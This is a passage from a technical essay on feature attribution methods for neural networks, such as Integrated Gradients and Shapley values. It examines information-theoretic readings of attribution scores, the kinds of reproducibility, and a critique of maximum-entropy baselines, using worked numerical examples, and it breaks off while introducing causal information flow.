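# Information-theoretic interpretations of feature attribution and their reproducibility

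## Attribution scores, entropy and what it means to reproduce an explanation

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts, or features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries of a medical record. The model is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on so many fitted numbers that a reader learns very little from inspecting them. The methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

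Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, uses bits to measure uncertainty and its reduction. Some researchers interpret feature attribution scores as amounts of information. They have also used this interpretation to explain why some explanations stay the same when the data changes and others do not. Judging the idea requires exact definitions from both feature attribution and information theory, and some care over the word "reproduce".

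### A small classifier and its scores

Take a spam filter with two features: x₁, the number of times the word "prize" occurs in a message, and x₂, the number of links. Its output is the probability that the message is spam:

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x₁ − x₂))

A message with neither feature gets 0.5. A message with one "prize" and two links gets 0.953. The attribution problem is to divide the credit for the 0.953 between the word and the links.

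The simplest candidate is the gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the other is held fixed. At (1, 2) it is 0.045 for both features. A second method, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature, which gives 0.045 for the word and 0.090 for the links. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this product a reasonable starting point, since practitioners routinely inspect coefficient times value in linear models. But a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Near 0.953 the filter's curve is already flattening, so the two products add up to 0.136 although the output has risen by 0.453. A more extreme example from the paper is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(t) equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes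 from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the model's only feature gets no credit.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along the way. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for missing information and from which contributions count. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, along a straight line. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the word "prize" scores 0.151 and the links 0.302. The sum is 0.453, exactly the rise in the output. This property is completeness: the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).

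Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point on the line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times ∂F/∂xᵢ at that point. Integrating g′(α) from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the sum gives the sum of the IG scores, so the two are equal.

The argument needs the derivatives to exist along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues require them to exist almost everywhere in the input space, which is not quite enough. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give the counterexample max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Every point on the straight line between them has x₁ = x₂, where the partial derivatives are undefined, so IG does not exist. In practice, a finite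 sum replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, and they advise checking the total attribution against F(x) − F(x′). For the spam filter, 20 equal steps give 0.437 instead of 0.453, while a single step gives 0.136, the same as gradient times input.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. Any smooth path from baseline to input gives the same sum, but a curved path will generally divide it differently from a straight one. The original argument for the straight path, which IG uses, was that only it treats interchangeable features alike. Researchers later found counterexamples to parts of that uniqueness claim, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since re-established IG's uniqueness using other sets of axioms.

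The baseline matters at least as much as the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image for vision or an all-zero vector for text. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice can change the scores, using the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½. From (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second changes along the path. Both results are correct for their baselines, so the statement "feature 1 contributed nothing" is incomplete unless it names the baseline.

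The other method that recurs throughout this subject comes from game theory. The Shapley value treats the features as players who join a team one at a time. Let v(S) be the worth of a set S of features, for instance the model's output when only those features have their actual values and the rest are at the baseline. With d features in all, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

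where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering, so φᵢ is the average amount that feature i adds on joining. In the spam filter, "prize" adds 0.231 if it joins first and 0.072 if it joins after the links, an average of 0.151. The links average 0.301. These scores nearly match IG's, but that is luck. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG credits the whole output to x₁, the smaller and therefore limiting feature, while the Shapley value splits it evenly.

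Attribution scores depend heavily on the choice of v. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they track, and how they summarise the effect. That behaviour can be something other than the prediction. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) build v from the entropy of the output, so that the scores divide up the model's uncertainty. According to *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), each choice of v answers a different question.

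### Uncertainty in bits

An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. In the account of Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, one bit is what an observer gains on ruling out half of the probability. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. Applying the same formula to the class probabilities a model gives for one input yields the output entropy. The spam filter's output entropy is 1 bit for the empty message and 0.275 bits for the input (1, 2).

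The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The divergence of P from Q is the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q when P is the truth. Someone who mistakes a fair coin for the three-in-four coin has an average extra surprise of 0.208 bits per toss, while the opposite mistake gives 0.189, so the divergence is not symmetric. The divergence of the spam filter's output at (1, 2) from its output at the empty message is 0.725 bits, which equals the fall in output entropy, 1 − 0.275. The two are equal because the reference distribution is fifty-fifty, and with any other reference they generally differ.

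Mutual information concerns two random variables and measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) illustrates it with two linked coins. Each coin is fair, but the two match four times in five. Seeing one coin leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the other (the tutorial prints 0.73), so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Mutual information is also the divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one that would hold if the coins were independent, so it is never negative.

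Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y, Z), is the mutual information between X and Y for an observer who already knows Z. It can be smaller or larger than the unconditional value. If three coins always land alike, any two share 1 bit, but 0 bits once the third is known. In the other example in Timme and Lapish, two fair coins are independent and a third shows heads whenever at least one of them does. The first two share 0 bits, but 0.19 bits once the third is known. Features behave in both ways. A duplicated pixel adds no information once its copy is known, and two words may be informative only in combination.

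For continuous quantities, the entropy formula becomes an integral and loses some of its meaning, because the result can be negative and depends on the units. Recording a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 adds log₂ 255, or about 8 bits, to the entropy, even though we know nothing more about the pixel. Mutual information does not depend on the units, as Pinkard and Waller point out, because it is calculated from a ratio of densities in which the units cancel.

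### One input or a distribution of inputs

Mutual information is an average over a joint distribution, but a local attribution, the kind most of this literature covers, explains one prediction for one input. If the input is fixed at a single value, H(X) is 0, so its mutual information with any output is also 0.

Suppose the label in the spam filter example is drawn at random with the probability that the filter assigns. If half of all messages are empty and half are of type (1, 2), the mutual information between message and label is 0.21 bits. If the share of type (1, 2) rises to 99 in 100, the mutual information falls to 0.012 bits. The filter and the individual messages are the same in both cases, and so are the IG scores for (1, 2).

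Mutual information is an average over inputs, and one could try to extract a single input's share of it. Neuroscientists faced this problem when they asked how much a nerve cell's response conveys about one particular stimulus. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018) compares four proposed measures. One is the divergence between the response distribution for that stimulus and the overall response distribution. Another is the drop in entropy from the overall distribution to the specific one. For the evenly mixed mailbox, the divergence assigns 0.253 bits to the message (1, 2) and 0.165 bits to the empty message, while the entropy drop assigns 0.571 and −0.153. Both pairs average to the mutual information of 0.21 bits, so that average gives no basis for choosing between them. Bezzi reports that the divergence is the only way of splitting up mutual information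 that never goes negative, and that the entropy drop is the only one that is fully additive. None of the four has all the attractive properties of mutual information. Anyone who refers to "the information in this input" has therefore chosen a definition as well as a distribution of inputs, whether or not they say so.

### Four kinds of repetition

Researchers use "reproducible" as loosely as "information". They apply it to at least four situations: re-encoding the data, perturbing the input, rerunning the method and retraining the model.

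Re-encoding changes how the numbers represent the data and adjusts the model to compensate, so that every prediction stays the same. Suppose the spam filter counts links in pairs and doubles the weight on that count. The gradient for links goes from 0.045 to 0.090, although the filter treats mail exactly as before. The IG score remains 0.302, provided the baseline is still a message without links. Adding a constant to the inputs is another such change, and the requirement that explanations stay the same under it is called input invariance. Implementation invariance is the related requirement that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores for the same inputs. IG meets this requirement because it uses only the function's gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not meet it. Both of these methods pass the output score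 backwards through the network layer by layer.

A small perturbation, such as faint noise on an image, changes the input but not the model. Robustness to such perturbations is called stability. One precise definition requires a constant L such that the distance between two attribution vectors is never more than L times the distance between their inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that raw gradients fail this requirement in practice. Some change in the scores may be correct, since the model may respond differently to the altered input, so a stability test must also check whether the prediction changes.

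In a rerun, the model and input stay the same, and only the method's random seed or settings differ. IG is deterministic for a given baseline and step count. Increasing the steps from 20 to 300 changes the spam filter's total from 0.437 to 0.452, a numerical error that the completeness check would detect. Computing Shapley values exactly takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so programs sample random orderings of the features. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, and two runs with few orderings can rank the features differently.

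Explanations disagree most when a model is retrained, even with the same training procedure. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis on models of student performance, compares five models trained from different seeds with five runs of the explanation method on a single model, using 100 representative students from each of four online courses. Importance scores varied widely when the model's seed changed, but much less when only the explainer's seed changed, and hardly at all in two of the courses.

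*Agree to Disagree* (2021) reports the same pattern for networks of identical architecture that differed in random seed, order of the training data or dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). Support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier, did not show it. The paper concludes that the networks had learned to rely on different features, and that the explanation techniques were not at fault. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) shows that, in theory, two deep models can give the same label to every point and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. This is possible because labels depend only on which class scores highest, so they barely constrain the gradients of the scores.

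An explanation that changes after retraining may therefore be accurate both times, whereas large differences between reruns on one model are a defect of the method. The level of comparison also matters. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps vary with the training seed, but finds that correlations between the region rankings of different models stay largely stable across seeds in two image architectures. Agreement alone doesn't prove much, because a method that gave every feature the same score for every input would pass all four tests.

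### The two claims about information

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022), a paper on how to choose the baseline, briefly presents the information-theoretic interpretation of attribution. It contains two distinct informal claims.

One claim is that IG measures a flow of information along its path. Tan describes the result as "the integral of information from high-entropy initiations to low-entropy destinations". The spam filter is consistent with this description, since its output entropy falls from 1 bit at the start of the path to 0.275 at the end. But the IG scores add up to 0.453, which is a difference between two probabilities, while the entropy falls by 0.725 bits. For the claim to be literally true, IG would have to integrate a rate of information gain, and the gradient of a probability is not obviously such a rate.

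The other claim is that output entropy measures how much information an input contains. Tan writes that "the maximum predictive entropy implies the minimum information content of the input vector". On this view, the best baseline is the input that leaves the model most uncertain. The claim assigns information to a single input without specifying a distribution over inputs, so it cannot be about mutual information as Shannon defined it.

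Tan uses both claims to explain why IG explanations "can be reproduced" after the same constant is added to every pixel, but not after a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. Both cases involve one trained network, with its input re-encoded and its first layer adjusted to compensate. Even if the explanations were reproduced in both cases, that would not show what happens to them when someone retrains the network from another seed.

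## Output entropy as a measure of how much an input tells the model

Researchers had no agreed way to measure how much information a candidate baseline for IG contains. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), which Tan builds on, discusses several candidates for image classifiers and the assumptions behind each. Tan proposes choosing between candidates by the model's output entropy.

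The argument starts from the premise that a baseline should be uninformative to the model, whatever a person may see in it. A black image looks empty to a person, but it is highly informative to a classifier that tells black images from white ones. Together with the claim that high output entropy means little information, this premise yields Tan's definition of the baseline:

x′ = argmaxₓ H(p(x))

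where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for x. Tan finds this input by gradient ascent, which changes an image's pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the entropy. The result does not depend on the image to be explained, so one search serves all of a model's predictions. A simpler "uniform" version gives every pixel the same value and needs only a sweep over the possible values.

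The maximum-entropy baseline differs somewhat from the one in the original IG paper, where Sundararajan and colleagues look for an input at which the prediction for the class in question is close to zero. The two criteria nearly agree with 1,000 classes, since each class has a probability of 0.001 at maximum entropy, but they differ greatly with two. In a spam filter, a score near zero means that the filter classifies the message as legitimate with high confidence, while maximum entropy requires a score of 0.5.

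### Toy data and handwritten digits

Tan first tested the idea on artificial tables in which only some of the features determine the label. The correct explanation is known from how the tables were built, and it assigns 1 to each relevant feature and 0 to the rest. Each table had 10,000 rows, and a two-layer network learned it with 100 per cent accuracy. Tan tried a range of baselines, each with the same value for every feature, computed IG in 100 steps for each, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores and the correct explanation. The divergence was lowest near the baseline value that gave the highest output entropy.

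Part of this agreement may have a simpler cause. The inputs in Tan's plots contain only zeros and ones, and the main result is for an input of all zeros. IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a baseline of 0 gives every feature of that input a score of 0, whatever the network has learned. A baseline of 1 does the same to an input of all ones. Any baseline between 0 and 1 avoids these automatic zero scores, and a network that separates zeros from ones is also likely to be most uncertain somewhere in that range.

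The next test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a digit classifier relies on, so Tan built a reference to stand in for the correct explanation. It was a weighted sum of the pixel scores from seventeen attribution methods, with weights set by a simple pixel-removal test. For 100 test images per network, Tan looked for the uniform baseline whose IG scores had the highest rank correlation with this reference.

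In two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, the best baselines almost coincided with the peak of the entropy curve. But both peaks lay near zero, so a preference for zero would have produced the same result. (Tan had rescaled the pixels to run from −0.42 for black to 2.82 for white, so zero is a dark grey.) Tan therefore added two networks whose entropy peaked well away from zero. The best baselines moved toward the new peaks but clustered around them less tightly. This is the most persuasive of Tan's results, because here the entropy hypothesis and the preference for zero make different predictions.

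The vote is a weak point because it may be biased towards zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes that gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation can both be read as implicitly using a zero baseline. Both methods are among the seventeen voters, as is IG. This bias could explain some of the agreement where entropy peaked near zero and some of the shortfall where it did not.

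### Scoring baselines by entropy

Tan's remaining evidence comes from an ablation test. Such tests replace the pixels that an explanation scores as positive and measure how far the prediction falls, because a good explanation should identify the pixels that matter. Tan objects that researchers disagree about which replacement value to use, and that the usual values may carry information. To show this, Tan ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent on the convolutional network's score for the predicted class and found many valid inputs that scored lower than the standard replacements, which by that measure still carried some information.

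The revised test replaces pixels with those of the maximum-entropy baseline and tracks output entropy instead of the class score. Higher scores are better. Tan's mean scores for IG with a selection of baselines are shown below, where ResNet18 is a larger convolutional network and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Baseline | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
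|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| Maximum entropy, uniform | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| White | 0.188 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| Blurred input | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| None (random scores) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

On the fully connected network, the maximum-entropy baseline clearly performs best. The uniform version's lead over the zero baseline is much less certain, because it is only 0.005, and the variance of about 0.067 over 10,000 images implies a standard error of roughly 0.0026 for each mean. The maximum-distance baseline, which sets each pixel to the value farthest from the one in the image, performs worst. According to Tan, this is because it preserves the object's outline and so contains information about the image under study.

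The results on the other networks are less favourable. On the convolutional network, the full maximum-entropy baseline scores below both the zero baseline and a blurred copy of the input, although the uniform version comes first. Another of Tan's tables gives lower scores for this network but the same order, with 0.342 for maximum entropy and 0.379 for zero. On ResNet18, Gaussian noise scores highest, by a margin too small to mean much with 1,000 images. Even random scores reach 0.322 there, so the test barely separates the baselines from chance. The choice of baseline also matters less than the choice of method. On the fully connected network, one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation scores 1.283, four times the score of IG with its best baseline. On the convolutional network it scores 0.330, slightly less than IG with that baseline.

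The test is also circular, because it measures entropy and replaces pixels using the maximum-entropy baseline, which is one of the baselines being compared. Only the IG scores from that baseline describe the replacement the test carries out, while scores from a black baseline describe what happens when pixels turn black. The maximum-entropy baseline's win on the fully connected network is therefore weak evidence in its favor. The results on the other two networks count for more, because it failed to win there despite this advantage.

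Tan's requirement of "conservativeness", that no input contain less information than the fully ablated one, is circular in a similar way. If information means low output entropy, the maximum-entropy baseline meets the requirement by definition, but the same would be true of any other measure of information if the baseline were defined as the input that minimises it. The guarantee also applies only to the fully ablated input. Replacing half of an image's pixels can lower the output entropy, for instance if those pixels made a digit ambiguous.

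In an earlier proposal, *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) placed the baseline on the decision boundary of a two-class model. With a threshold of 0.5, entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit there. They measured information by the absolute log-odds, the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities. As they removed features, only their neutral baseline brought this measure steadily down to zero on both of their datasets. The endpoint was guaranteed, since the log-odds is zero at a probability of 0.5. They also ran a test that does not use log-odds, in which they replaced the top-scoring features with averages, retrained the model and measured the loss of performance. The neutral baseline did best on credit-card data. On synthetic data, drawing baselines from the dataset did best, followed by zero and the neutral baseline.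 Retraining tests are subject to mask leakage, but they provide a check that does not rely on the quantity used to define the baseline.

### What the entropy is measured against

Tan takes the information in an input to be roughly proportional to 1/H, where H is the output entropy. Since 1/H falls whenever H rises, it selects the same baseline as any other decreasing function of entropy. But it is a poor measure of the amount of information, starting with its unit, which is the inverse of a bit. At maximum entropy it equals 1/log₂K for K classes, so it assigns a positive amount of information even to the supposedly uninformative baseline. It also grows without limit as the model approaches certainty. When a two-class model's top probability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, for example, 1/H rises from 88 to 679.

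A better alternative is log₂K − H, which is measured in bits, equals zero when all classes are equally probable, and never exceeds log₂K. In the same two-class example, it rises from 0.989 to 0.999 bits. Like the spam filter's 0.725 bits, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output from the uniform distribution, so it measures information relative to an observer who starts with equal odds on every class. That starting point is not always appropriate. In the evenly mixed mailbox, 1 − H averages 0.36 bits, while the mutual information is 0.21 bits. The 0.15-bit difference arises because 73 per cent of this mail is spam, which an observer could know without opening a message.

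The discrepancy can be serious when classes are imbalanced. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100. An uninformative scan should leave a well-calibrated model's probability at 0.01, where the entropy is only 0.08 bits. The maximum-entropy baseline is instead a scan that raises the probability to 0.5, which provides 2.33 bits of information relative to the base rate. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have equal or nearly equal numbers of images in each class, so Tan's experiments could not have revealed the problem. Choosing the input whose output is closest to the base rates would repair the definition, but the baseline would then no longer be the one with maximum entropy.

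### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Even with balanced classes, a model can be uncertain either because it has found no evidence or because it has found strong evidence for incompatible answers. Evidential neural networks distinguish these cases by giving each class k an amount of evidence eₖ. With αₖ = eₖ + 1 and S the sum of all αₖ, the probability of class k is αₖ/S. The "vacuity", a measure of missing evidence, is K/S, where K is the number of classes.

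*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) compares the two-class cases α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50). Both give probabilities of one half and an entropy of 1 bit, but the vacuity is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same comparison with three classes and concludes that entropy cannot distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

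Photographs can produce the same conflict. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) gave a network a picture of a parachutist near the Statue of Liberty. The network had no class for statues and split its belief between parachute (0.47) and church (0.33). The evidence for "parachute" came mainly from the parachutist and the evidence for "church" from the statue. Vacuity was only 0.21, which means the network found a good deal of evidence in the picture even though that evidence did not favor a single class strongly.

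Two baselines with the same output entropy can give different attributions. Take a classifier that tells 4s from 9s, and let x₁ and x₂ measure how strongly the strokes of a 4 and of a 9 appear. Let the log-odds of "4" be x₁ − x₂. A blank image, (0, 0), and an image with both digits superimposed, (1, 1), both have log-odds of 0 and the maximum entropy of 1 bit. For a clean 4, (1, 0), IG applied to the log-odds gives (1, 0) with the blank image as baseline, which credits the presence of a 4. With the superimposed image as baseline, it gives (0, 1), which credits the absence of a 9. Only the blank image matches the usual idea of missing information, but entropy does not distinguish it from the superimposed one.

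Unfamiliar inputs do not reliably produce high entropy either. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that ReLU networks are almost always highly confident on inputs far from their training data. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, compared the entropy of digit classifiers on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits with several plausible labels, and pictures of clothing, which the classifiers had never seen. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits but took arbitrary values for the clothing. The same clothing picture could have low entropy in one network and high entropy in another trained on the same data.

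Comparing predictions from several networks can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues use the standard identity that the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. If one network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Of this, 0.47 bits are uncertainty within each network and 0.53 bits are disagreement between them. A maximum-entropy baseline comes from a single network, so it does not reflect this disagreement.

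### Calibration and temperature

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that it is right in 80 per cent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts earlier findings that modern deep networks are more overconfident than older ones, though the newer vision transformers tend to be better calibrated on familiar data than convolutional networks. Overconfidence lowers output entropy, which inflates any estimate of information based on that entropy.

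The usual correction divides the network's raw class scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature increases the entropy but keeps the classes in the same order. At a temperature of 2, the spam filter still sorts every message as before, but its probability for the message (1, 2) falls from 0.953 to 0.818, and 1 − H falls from 0.725 to 0.315 bits.

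With two classes, changing the temperature does not change the maximum-entropy baseline, because equal class scores remain equal when divided by the temperature. The same is true for any number of classes if some input makes them all exactly equally probable. If no input does, the baseline can change. For example, suppose one input gives three classes the probabilities (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001) and another gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Their entropies are 1.01 and 0.92 bits. At a temperature of 2, they become 1.13 and 1.39 bits, so the second input now has the higher entropy.

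A defender of the proposal can reply that calibration is irrelevant because an explanation should describe the model's uncertainty, justified or not. That answers the complaint about overconfidence, but it does not settle how many bits an input contains when two filters make identical decisions and give different bit counts. Calibration also wouldn't validate the entropy of an optimised baseline, because engineers fit the temperature on ordinary labelled data and the baseline may look nothing like that data.

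### Many inputs share the maximum

Tan's formula refers to the input with the highest entropy, but there may be many such inputs. In a two-class model whose log-odds is x₁x₂, for example, every point on either axis has log-odds of 0, and therefore a probability of one half and the maximum entropy of 1 bit. The input to explain is (1, 2), which has log-odds of 2.

From the baseline (0, 0), the straight path is (α, 2α). The derivative of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the IG scores are

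IG₁ = 1 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 1 and IG₂ = 2 × ∫₀¹ α dα = 1

From the baseline (5, 0), the path is (5 − 4α, 2α), and the scores are

IG₁ = −4 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = −4 and IG₂ = 2 × ∫₀¹ (5 − 4α) dα = 6

Both pairs sum to 2, as completeness requires, but the first feature supports the prediction in one explanation and opposes it in the other. The same disagreement occurs when we explain the probability instead of the log-odds. The scores are then 0.19 and 0.19 from (0, 0), and −0.26 and 0.64 from (5, 0).

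One could break the tie by choosing the maximum-entropy point nearest to the input, which is (0, 2). IG then gives (2, 0), so the first feature receives all the credit. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical data, describes a similar ideal baseline. It has a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in a minimal set of causally relevant features, which then receive the whole attribution. In the example, however, (1, 0) also qualifies because it too changes only one feature, and it gives the attribution (0, 2). Such baselines also depend on the input, which Tan regards as a defect.

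Izzo and colleagues had already noted that infinitely many inputs can produce the same neutral output, even in a single-layer network. They narrow the choice by setting every feature to the same percentile of its own distribution, or to the opposite percentile if the feature has a negative weight. This works directly only for models whose output rises or falls steadily with each feature. For deeper networks, they apply the method layer by layer, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

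With image classifiers, far more inputs can tie. Making ten classes equally probable imposes nine conditions, since the probabilities must sum to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so if any image meets the conditions, the solutions should normally form a 3,063-dimensional set. Tan's uniform baseline has only one adjustable value, so it will usually have a single best setting, but that setting will rarely make all ten classes equally probable.

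Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, took random slices through the input space of trained networks and used gradient descent to find inputs with chosen class probabilities, including one tenth for each CIFAR-10 class. They note that this search reaches inputs that random sampling would be unlikely to find. The regions where a network confidently predicted a single class had more than 3,000 dimensions, whereas about 98 directions captured 90 per cent of the variation among real images of a class. Most inputs that a network labels confidently therefore look nothing like photographs, and Tan's formula does not restrict the search for maximum entropy to natural images.

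Tan argues that the optimised baseline reflects correlations between pixels because the trained model has learned the distribution of the data. But a classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, not the probability of the image itself. Sarpong and Commey describe how this affects IG. A path that starts outside the data passes through a region where the training data does not constrain the gradients, and IG adds those gradients to the scores.

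Tan does not report testing whether searches from different starting images reach the same maximum-entropy baseline or give the same IG scores. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) reports a comparable test for baseline values learned by a different criterion. Starting from several initial settings, the values converged to similar results except in a few dimensions, which had more than one local minimum.

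## Whether an integral along an input path measures information flow

Tan also claims that IG adds up information as the input moves away from the baseline. However, Tan integrates the gradient of a class score, which is not an amount of information. Completeness holds for any output whose derivatives exist along the path, so the same integral could instead divide up a change in log-odds, log-probability or output entropy. These changes differ in size and unit, and the features' shares can also differ depending on which one is divided up.

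### Four outputs of one model

The spam filter example doesn't show the problem, because the filter's two features always have equal gradients. For any output that depends only on the log-odds, the links get two thirds of the credit and the word "prize" gets one third. The 0.725-bit fall in entropy would therefore split into 0.483 and 0.242 bits, the same proportions as for the probability.

The proportions change when one feature acts later on the path than the other. Suppose a two-class model has log-odds L = x₁ + x₂². At the baseline (0, 0), the log-odds are 0 and each class has a probability of one half. At the input (1, 1), the log-odds are 2 and the first class has a probability of 0.881. On the straight path both features equal α, so L = α + α², and L rises at a rate of 1 through x₁ and 2α through x₂. For any output G that depends only on L, the chain rule gives

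IG₁ = ∫₀¹ G′(L) dα and IG₂ = ∫₀¹ 2α G′(L) dα

The derivative G′(L) weights each part of the path. The table shows the weight and the scores for four outputs, where p is the probability of the first class. The last two outputs use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

| Output | Weight G′(L) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
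| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.203 | 0.178 | 0.381 |
| Log-probability (nats) | 1 − p | 0.317 | 0.250 | 0.566 |
| Fall in entropy (nats) | L p(1 − p) | 0.143 | 0.185 | 0.328 |

The two features receive equal attribution for log-odds, x₁ receives more for log-probability, and x₂ receives more for entropy. The weight for log-probability falls from 0.5 to 0.12 along the path, which favours x₁ because x₂ contributes mostly in the second half. The weight for entropy starts at zero, because entropy peaks at the baseline and its slope there is zero. It then rises to about 0.22 near the end, which favours x₂. Integrating entropy from any maximum-entropy baseline therefore gives the first steps of the path almost no weight.

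Only some of these totals can be interpreted as information, and the 0.381 rise in probability is not one of them. The change in log-probability is, because it shows that the first class becomes 0.566 nats less surprising and the second becomes 1.434 nats more surprising. The fall in entropy takes both classes into account and measures information relative to equal odds.

Log-odds are a borderline case. By Bayes' rule, a change in log-odds is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, a common measure of the weight of evidence. But the weight of evidence has no upper limit, while the uncertainty about a label with two possible values is at most 0.693 nats, so the 2 nats of evidence in the example are not 2 nats of information about the label.

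Entropy scores can also miss a change in the predicted class. If the log-odds are −2 at the baseline and +2 at the input, the probability of the first class rises from 0.119 to 0.881, but the entropy is the same at both ends. The scores therefore sum to zero, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the final prediction from the first is 1.52 nats. An entropy integral gives a sensible total only if the baseline is at or near maximum entropy, as Tan proposes.

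Even then, the total does not determine how it is split between the features. One could replace the entropy at each point of the path with the divergence between the prediction there and the final prediction. In the example, this divergence falls from 0.328 nats at the baseline to 0 at the input, so the total is the same as for entropy. Its weight is 0.881 − p, which is largest at the start, and the scores are 0.197 for x₁ and 0.130 for x₂. The larger score now goes to x₁, whereas entropy gave it to x₂ on the same straight path. Both quantities are standard measures of information, and IG provides no reason to prefer one.

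### What a flow of information would require

Hydrologists trace a river's water by adding a dye that does not occur in it and looking for the dye downstream. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define information flow through a similar intervention. Let p(y|do(x)) be the probability of y when someone sets X to x, as opposed to merely observing that X equals x. The flow from X to Y is

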